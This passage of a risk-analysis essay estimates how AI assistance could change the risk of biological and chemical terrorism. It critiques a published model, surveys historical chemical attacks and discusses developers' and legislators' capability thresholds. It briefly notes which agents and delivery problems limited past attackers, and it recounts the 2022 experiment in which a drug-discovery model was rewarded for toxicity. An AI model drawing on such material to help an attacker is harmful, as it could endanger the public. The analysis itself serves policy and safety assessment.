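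The reviewers also disagreed strongly, which the medians do not show. On several factors, some reviewers' 90 percent ranges did not overlap. Four reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely than others to become violent extremists, and two thought they were more likely. One reviewer suggested that cuts to American science funding might radicalise scientists, and another suggested that the experience of COVID-19 would put people off biological weapons.

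Righetti sides with the two and assumes that biology PhDs are ten times as likely to try as science graduates. If PhDs were only as likely to try as graduates, the summary values would give an annual risk of about 0.06 percent before AI assistance and 1.2 percent after it. The final risk would be lower, but the increase would be 18-fold instead of eightfold, because assuming less dangerous specialists reduces the estimated risk before AI assistance by a larger proportion than the risk after it.

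### Attackers who adapt

Terrorists may change their behaviour in response to defences, unlike a pump, which works the same way after an engineer installs a backup. The US National Research Council made this point in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), which criticised the department for assigning fixed probabilities to terrorists' choices and recommended treating terrorists as intelligent opponents. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, added that attackers may know things that the analyst does not, and may even use the defender's assessment to choose a target.

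A model can mislead if it assumes a fixed probability that attackers will choose each method. In an invented example, ten attackers a year split evenly between two methods, each with a 10 percent chance of success, so one attack a year succeeds on average. If a government blocks one method completely, the model predicts half as many successes. But if the five attackers who would have used that method switch to the other, an average of one attack a year will still succeed.

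This is a good reason not to use Righetti's model on its own to choose between safeguards. It matters less for his main purpose, estimating how much a new capability would add to the risk before anyone takes countermeasures. But attackers could still respond to the capability, and he allows for this only by doubling intent among people without biology PhDs.

How strongly people respond to the new capability could matter more than the capability itself. The risk after AI assistance would be 0.8 percent a year if nobody became more likely to try an attack, but 6.6 percent if intent in each group rose by the same factor as laboratory success. Righetti's own tests show a similar interaction among science graduates. Raising only their laboratory success to 10 percent leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their intent to one per million leaves expected deaths below 33,000,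 but making both changes raises the total above 100,000.

### People who pass one obstacle may pass the next

Several reviewers of an early draft pointed out that people who succeed in the laboratory may be unusually good at everything else too. Righetti raised his estimate of practical success to allow for this, but the adjustment was a judgement and may have been too small.

If everyone who could do the laboratory work also overcame every practical obstacle, the annual risk would be 0.34 percent before AI assistance and 3.8 percent after it. This objection could therefore raise the original estimates by a factor of two to three at most, which is much less than the difference made by uncertainty about intent.

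The correlation could also be weak. One reviewer pointed out that the person who handles the science may be terrible at keeping a secret. Another said that laboratory and practical success were too intertwined to estimate one after the other. If AI gets less capable people through the laboratory stage, as Righetti assumes, it could weaken the correlation further.

### What can be checked

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the same type of calculation to cyberattacks and biological attacks, with the aim of finding a minimum threshold that all AI companies could share. It gives an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, but finds the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support any number and uses the calculation there only to identify what is missing.

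The FBI alone received 859,532 cybercrime complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Surveys of victims and spending on security suggest that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The top of that range is ten times the bottom. Righetti's range for expected deaths from deliberate epidemics before AI assistance is much wider, from 146 to 35,000 a year, a factor of 240, and there is no record of deaths from such epidemics to narrow it.

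The contrast is less sharp for individual factors. The cyber model's success rates, attack volumes and release conditions are guesses offered as illustrations. In biology, degree statistics support the estimated number of people, natural epidemics give some guide to deaths, and trials can test laboratory success. In the Active Site trial, 6.6 percent of novices without AI completed the core tasks. These tasks were easier than Righetti's definition of success, but if 6.6 percent replaced his 1 percent for science graduates, the risk before AI assistance would be about 0.4 percent a year. If AI then added ten percentage points to the success rate, the total risk would rise less than fivefold.

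Nobody can test intent or escalation in a trial, and attacks are too rare to check the final estimate against data. The model is therefore better at showing which assumptions matter than at establishing the true annual risk. It is still useful because someone who thinks 1.05 percent is far too high has to say which factor is wrong and by how much.

### From expected harm to a capability threshold

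Developers and regulators set capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that trigger stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm. In its example from cyber risk, Google DeepMind's threshold refers to added harm and OpenAI's to what a model can do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. A regulator can use a risk model to compare the two by working backwards from a tolerable level of harm to the ability that would cause it.

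Righetti sets his benchmark for severe harm at $100 billion. He values each death at $8.75 million, in line with American government practice, so 12,000 additional deaths a year are worth about $105 billion. He attributes the benchmark to OpenAI's safety framework, but the definition he quotes is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage. His result meets that definition because of the number of deaths, although $105 billion is less than the damage it specifies.

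California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act set a much lower threshold. They cover risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Every epidemic in Righetti's model would kill at least 200 times as many people as SB 53's threshold of 50. These laws and OpenAI's definition specify how severe an event must be but not what annual probability is acceptable, so a regulator who wants an annual limit has to choose one.

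The table works backwards from three possible limits, using 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. The last column shows how large a gain in science graduates' laboratory success would reach each limit if nothing else changed.

| Limit on added harm per year | Added annual probability | Gain in laboratory success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | 0.002 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| 2,000 deaths | 0.08 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
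| $100 billion, or about 11,400 deaths | 0.46 percentage points | 12 percentage points |

No affordable trial could detect a gain of 0.05 points, which is one extra success among 2,000 people. The 153-person Active Site trial could not rule out a gain of about 7 points, so it could not show that mid-2025 models were below the two-point limit. A strict limit on expected harm would therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as written tests, or on caution. The 12-point gain is less reassuring because about 5 points would be enough if the gain also doubled the number of science graduates who try.

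Whether Righetti's AI scenario reaches $100 billion depends on choices that have little to do with AI.

| Choice | Added deaths per year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's medians, $8.75 million per death | 12,000 | $105 billion |
| Righetti's medians, $3 million per death | 12,000 | $36 billion |
| Median of all reviewers, $8.75 million per death | 6,000 | $53 billion |
| Averages implied by Righetti's ranges, $8.75 million per death | About 50,000 | About $430 billion |

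The $3 million figure comes from his appendix, where he marks it as the preferred estimate although his calculation uses the higher American one.

The last row matters most for expected harm. Righetti calls his 2,000 and 14,000 "expected deaths", but they are the medians of his simulation. An expected value is an average, which a few very bad outcomes can pull far above the median in a skewed distribution. If his results are roughly lognormal, the averages are about 8,000 deaths a year before AI assistance and 58,000 after it. A regulator who compared the medians with a limit on expected harm would understate the harm about fourfold.

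### Choosing with a range this wide

Righetti puts the damage added by AI in his main scenario at between $10 billion and $1 trillion a year. Some decisions do not require anything more precise. A safeguard that removed half of this damage would be worth at least $5 billion a year even at the low end, so a government should accept one that costs $1 billion. If it cost $20 billion, it would be a bad buy at the low end and a good one at his central estimate of $100 billion. The government would then have to decide how much weight to give the higher figures.

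Righetti argues for targeted safeguards, such as limiting who can use the most dangerous capabilities. He compares them to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. His figures support this if the safeguards are cheap and work reasonably well. They are much less useful for deciding whether to delay a model that could also bring large medical benefits, because he does not estimate those benefits.

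A decision-maker can also pay to narrow the range, and intent is the best place to start. For biology PhDs, the ranges of the separate factors imply a 90 percent interval for the annual risk that spans a factor of about 360, if the factors are independent and roughly lognormal. Knowing the intent factor exactly would narrow that to about 40, compared with about 220 for laboratory success. Police and intelligence services could help by telling risk analysts, in confidence, how many people have seriously tried to make a biological weapon and what training they had.

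## Why chemical risk needs a separate estimate

Terrorists have used chemical weapons about 200 times since 1990, so a forecaster can calculate a rate from real attacks. Righetti had to build a rate for deliberate epidemics from guesses about skill and intent, because they have left no such record. AI developers nevertheless tend to assess chemical and epidemic risks together.

### State use since 1915

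Germany released chlorine near Ypres in April 1915, and by the end of the First World War gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers, about 1 percent of the military dead. Counting that war, states have used chemical weapons in at least six conflicts, or about one every 18 years. Iraq's attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed several thousand people. The US government estimated that the Syrian government's August 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people.

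More than 90 percent of chemical attacks in the Syrian war used industrial chemicals, mainly chlorine, according to research cited in the US National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024). Sarin is much harder to produce than these cruder weapons, and Syria had help getting the ingredients. Leitenberg reports that a senior Russian official twice arranged for Syria to receive large quantities of them between 1992 and 1994. Few terrorist groups could expect similar help.

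### Attacks by non-state groups

Several teams have counted chemical attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, with different results.

| Study | Period | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues | 1970–2015 | 292 | about 2,000 | 7 |
| DeLuca and colleagues | 1970–2017 | 383 | not given | not given |
| Tin, Pepper and colleagues | 1970–2018 | 347 | 921 | 2.7 |
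| Tin and Ciottone | 1970–2019 | 292 | 284 | 1.0 |
| Castro-Delgado and colleagues | 1970–2021 | 353 | unreliable | unreliable |

The highest average, seven deaths per incident, comes from *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015* (Santos, El Zahran and colleagues, 2019). About six nerve-gas incidents, averaging 224 deaths each, account for two thirds of the total deaths. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin killed only about 20 people, so most of the nerve-gas deaths must have another source. The paper cites reports on Syrian sarin attacks, and including Ghouta would explain nearly all of the remaining deaths. If Ghouta was included, the average counts a government's attack as terrorism, and removing it lowers the average to roughly two.

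The next two death tolls differ mainly because the papers define a chemical attack differently. *Chemical Warfare Agents in Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Pepper and colleagues, 2021) included the killing of some 200 members of a Ugandan cult in 2000, many of whom died in a church fire. *Chemical Agent Use in Terrorist Events* (Tin and Ciottone, 2022) counted only attacks in which a chemical was the primary weapon. This narrower count had 55 fewer attacks and 637 fewer deaths, so fire and explosives probably caused many of the deaths in the wider one.

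The rate of chemical attacks has changed severalfold twice in about a decade, and AI played no part in either change. *Five Decades of Global Chemical Terror Attacks* (DeLuca, Chai et al., 2020) reports that the average rose from 6 a year in 1970–2011 to 24.9 in 2011–2017, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Syria. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma et al., 2025) reports that attacks peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year by 2020–2021. Its yearly counts are more useful than its total of 44 deaths, which cannot be right because its own table includes an incident with 200.

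Most chemical attacks kill nobody. Using START's data for 1990 to 2020, the National Academies count about 400 incidents in which ideologically motivated people pursued chemical weapons, about half of which ended in use. They could confirm deaths from the chemical in only about 12 percent of the uses, and injuries in about 40 percent. Fewer than a dozen perpetrators caused most of the casualties. The total death toll is at least 150 and possibly over 900, depending on how many doubtful reports an analyst accepts.

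Injury figures are even less certain. The Global Terrorism Database lists 5,500 injuries from the Tokyo subway attack, about 40 percent of all chemical injuries it records, but the National Academies give a figure of 1,050 injuries for all of Aum's sarin attacks.

Chemical terrorism has been far deadlier than biological terrorism. Tin and colleagues found an average of 2.22 deaths per chemical event and 0.15 per biological event, although both figures include plots that never led to an attack.

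### Al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State

Insurgents in Iraq carried out 15 chlorine attacks in 2006 and 2007, killing 115 people and injuring more than 850, according to *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, a 2025 review. A former CIA officer whom Bergen interviewed for CTC Sentinel said the blasts caused the deaths. If that is right, a forecaster estimating how deadly chlorine is in terrorists' hands should count 15 attacks but few or no deaths from chlorine.

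Other Iraqi insurgents tried to make military agents. Leitenberg describes a network that recruited two chemists in succession from late 2003 and bought them supplies through sympathetic businessmen. Some supplies were unsuitable, neither chemist was competent, and investigators had broken up the network by June 2004. Insurgents also found chemical munitions left over from the 1980s and put them in roadside bombs, but these had little effect as chemical weapons because the insurgents had finished agent without an effective way to deliver it.

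The Islamic State had much better conditions. It controlled Mosul, where its staff could work undisturbed, and had a large income. It attracted about 40,000 recruits, yet a single French national appears to have been responsible for the chemical work. He made mustard agent in 2015. According to Leitenberg, no other non-state group had made a chemical warfare agent since Aum first produced sarin about 22 years earlier.

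Territory and money therefore gave the group time, materials and privacy, but not an effective weapon. The agent was of poor quality and production was slow. The group fired the agent in mortar rounds and rockets not designed for chemicals, so much of it would have been lost on impact. Leitenberg cites a private tally of 76 chemical attacks up to October 2017, of which 17 involved mustard, and found no reported deaths. He warns that the tally may be much too high because it relied on the Syrian government and the Islamic State, both of which wanted to exaggerate. The National Academies attribute only 31 uses to the group.

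### Two annual rates

The table applies the Jeffreys prior to two levels of severity. The first count is 12 percent of about 200 uses. The second count is zero, because neither database contains a non-state chemical attack that killed 1,000 people.

| Severity | Events | Period | Rate | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chemical killed at least one person | about 24 | 1990–2020 | 0.8 a year | 0.55 to 1.1 a year |
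| The attack killed 1,000 or more | 0 | 1970–2024 | 0.9% a year | 0.004% to 3.5% a year |

At 0.8 a year, there is about a 55 percent chance of at least one fatal attack in any given year.

The first interval is too narrow because it assumes a constant rate. If 12 percent of attacks had been fatal in every period, DeLuca and colleagues' averages would imply 0.7 fatal attacks a year before the Syrian war and 3 during it, and the counts for 2020–2021 would imply about 0.5. A range of 0.5 to 3 fatal attacks a year better reflects the uncertainty of a forecaster who cannot predict the next war.

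The estimated rate also depends on which attacks are counted. Binder's later count for START includes 65 attacks between 1990 and 2024 in which a CBRN agent killed someone, nearly all of them probably chemical. That is 1.9 a year, more than double the rate in the table. The National Academies counted only deaths they could confirm, and they used an earlier edition of the data.

The second rate depends on the death threshold the analyst chooses. In 1978, the People's Temple, a cult led by Jim Jones, killed more than 900 people with poison, nearly all of them its own members. Lowering the threshold to 900 and counting that case would triple the rate to 2.7 percent a year. An estimate of the danger to the public can reasonably exclude the case, because the cult controlled its victims in a way that no outside attacker could.

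### Quantity and delivery

A chemical cannot multiply after an attack the way an infection can. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to more than 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of transmission.

For a chemical attack, the number of deaths is roughly

*D* × *s*

where *D* is the number of lethal doses released and *s* is the share of them that reach a victim. To kill ten times as many people, an attacker needs ten times as much of the chemical or a delivery method that is ten times as efficient. Information can help with both, but it does not supply tonnes of material, and weather or an unstable product can defeat a good plan. The National Academies conclude from Aum's case that a rich group able to make a sophisticated nerve agent may still lack the technology to disperse it.

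Large quantities of toxic chemicals can kill thousands of people without any attacker. In 1984, a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 3,700. The risk of sabotage at such a plant depends mainly on site security, and better chemistry advice would change it little, so it needs its own estimate. The National Academies cite a count of only 21 attacks on chemical facilities in forty years.

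These limits also affect the tail of the distribution. Clauset and Woodard note that unconventional weapons produce a larger share of very deadly attacks than guns, knives or explosives do. But anyone who extrapolates from small chemical attacks to larger ones assumes that nothing prevents the larger ones, even though they require more material. The chemical tail should therefore drop off sooner than the tail for epidemics.

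The old rate for attacks that kill 1,000 people should still hold if an AI system only explains chemistry. The Islamic State already had someone who could make mustard agent but still failed to kill many people with it. The old rate would be less reliable if AI also helped with engineering, since part of the delivery problem is a lack of knowledge. Forecasters could not rely on the record to detect this change, because even a threefold rise from 0.9 percent would leave the rate inside the old interval.

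### Better guidance for people who already try

Far more people attempt chemical attacks than biological ones, so a small rise in the success rate of chemical attacks could matter more than a large rise in that of biological attacks. Most of the chemical perpetrators in START's data acquired an agent and made some kind of weapon, but the weapon usually killed nobody. If better guidance raised the fatal share from 12 to 24 percent, the number of fatal attacks would rise from 0.8 to about 1.5 a year, even with no increase in attempts.

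Guidance might also lead attackers to choose deadlier chemicals. Of the incidents involving chlorine, 27 of 41 ended in use, compared with 4 of 20 for sarin. If sarin plots had gone as far as chlorine plots, there would have been about 13 uses in 31 years instead of 4. (VX, another nerve agent, does not fit this pattern, with 9 uses in 14 incidents.)

Some evidence suggests that knowledge helps. A study of individual perpetrators, described by the National Academies, found that those with more education were more likely to use a chemical or biological agent successfully, and that attacks by people with a college education injured far more people. But education was known for only 84 people, and graduates may also have more money, patience and access to materials. A chatbot would provide only some of the advantages that come with a degree.

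A capability jump could therefore raise the rate of fatal attacks more than the limits on quantity suggest. But if the number of uses stayed at about 6.5 a year, the rate could rise at most eightfold, which would require every use to be fatal. A doubling is more plausible, and the wars in Iraq and Syria changed the number of attacks by more than a factor of two.

### The 2022 experiment

A 2022 drug-discovery experiment is still the best-known evidence on AI and chemical weapons. A Swiss government institute for protection against such weapons had asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, to investigate whether software like its own could be misused. Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel that a scientist took a model designed to find safe drugs and rewarded it for toxicity instead. Some of the thousands of molecules it generated were predicted to be more toxic than known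 chemical warfare agents.

Audrey Kurth Cronin replies that a proposed molecule is not yet a usable weapon. She draws a comparison with pharmaceutical companies, which use the same method and find very few usable products among millions of candidates. The comparison is good, but a weapon does not have to be safe for patients, so some compounds that fail as drugs might work as poisons.

A stronger objection is that terrorists have never lacked toxic chemicals. At least 90 of the roughly 200 uses the National Academies counted involved ordinary industrial chemicals. An unknown molecule would be harder to make and handle than a known agent, and a terrorist would gain little from it. In 2024, the National Academies judged it unlikely that anyone would turn such predictions into weapons within about five years. States have more to gain, because they employ chemists who could test the predictions,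 and Tin and colleagues worry that new agents might fall outside existing controls.

The experiment therefore shows a large jump at a step that was not stopping terrorists. Help with known chemicals would be more relevant to them. In 2024 the National Academies were unsure whether language models increased the risk from known chemicals at all, partly because the information online was poor. Models have improved a lot since then, so that judgement needs updating.

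### One threshold for two risks

Recent evidence specific to chemistry is scarce. The laboratory trials of 2025 and 2026 were about biology, and no comparable trial of novices doing chemical work appears to be public. Tech Against Terrorism's 2026 test of 27 models covered weapons of mass destruction in general, and the results Bergen reports do not show how many models gave useful help with chemical weapons.

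Developers' thresholds have the same problem. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 each cover both chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI also puts the two in one category. This makes safeguards easier to design, since the same filters and account checks can cover both. But when a developer announces that a model has crossed a joint threshold, a forecaster can't tell from the announcement which rate to raise. If the evidence was a virology test, the forecaster learns almost nothing about chemical attacks. A model below the threshold might still help people use common chemicals more effectively, which could cause more deaths without coming close to a catastrophe.

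A combined estimate of chemical and biological risk can hide changes in chemical risk. The National Academies' figures imply between 5 and 30 deaths a year from chemical terrorism, while Righetti's model gives about 2,000 a year from deliberate epidemics before AI assistance. Chemical attacks would make up nearly all of the expected attacks but less than 2 percent of the combined expected deaths, so the number of chemical attacks could double and barely change the expected death toll.

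Estimating chemical risk separately could also let analysts detect a jump much sooner, using counts of chemical attacks. If AI doubled the rate of fatal attacks from 0.8 to 1.6 a year, analysts would need about seven and a half years of counts, on average, for the evidence to favour the higher rate by ten to one. Reaching the same confidence about epidemics would take about 256 years without one. A new war could produce the same rise in chemical attacks, so analysts would also have to check whether the attackers had used AI and whether it had helped them.

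Public data are only beginning to cover the relevant years. Castro-Delgado and colleagues' counts stop in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. START's counts run to 2024 and show no surge. Neither dataset covers 2025 or 2026, when AI models became much more capable.
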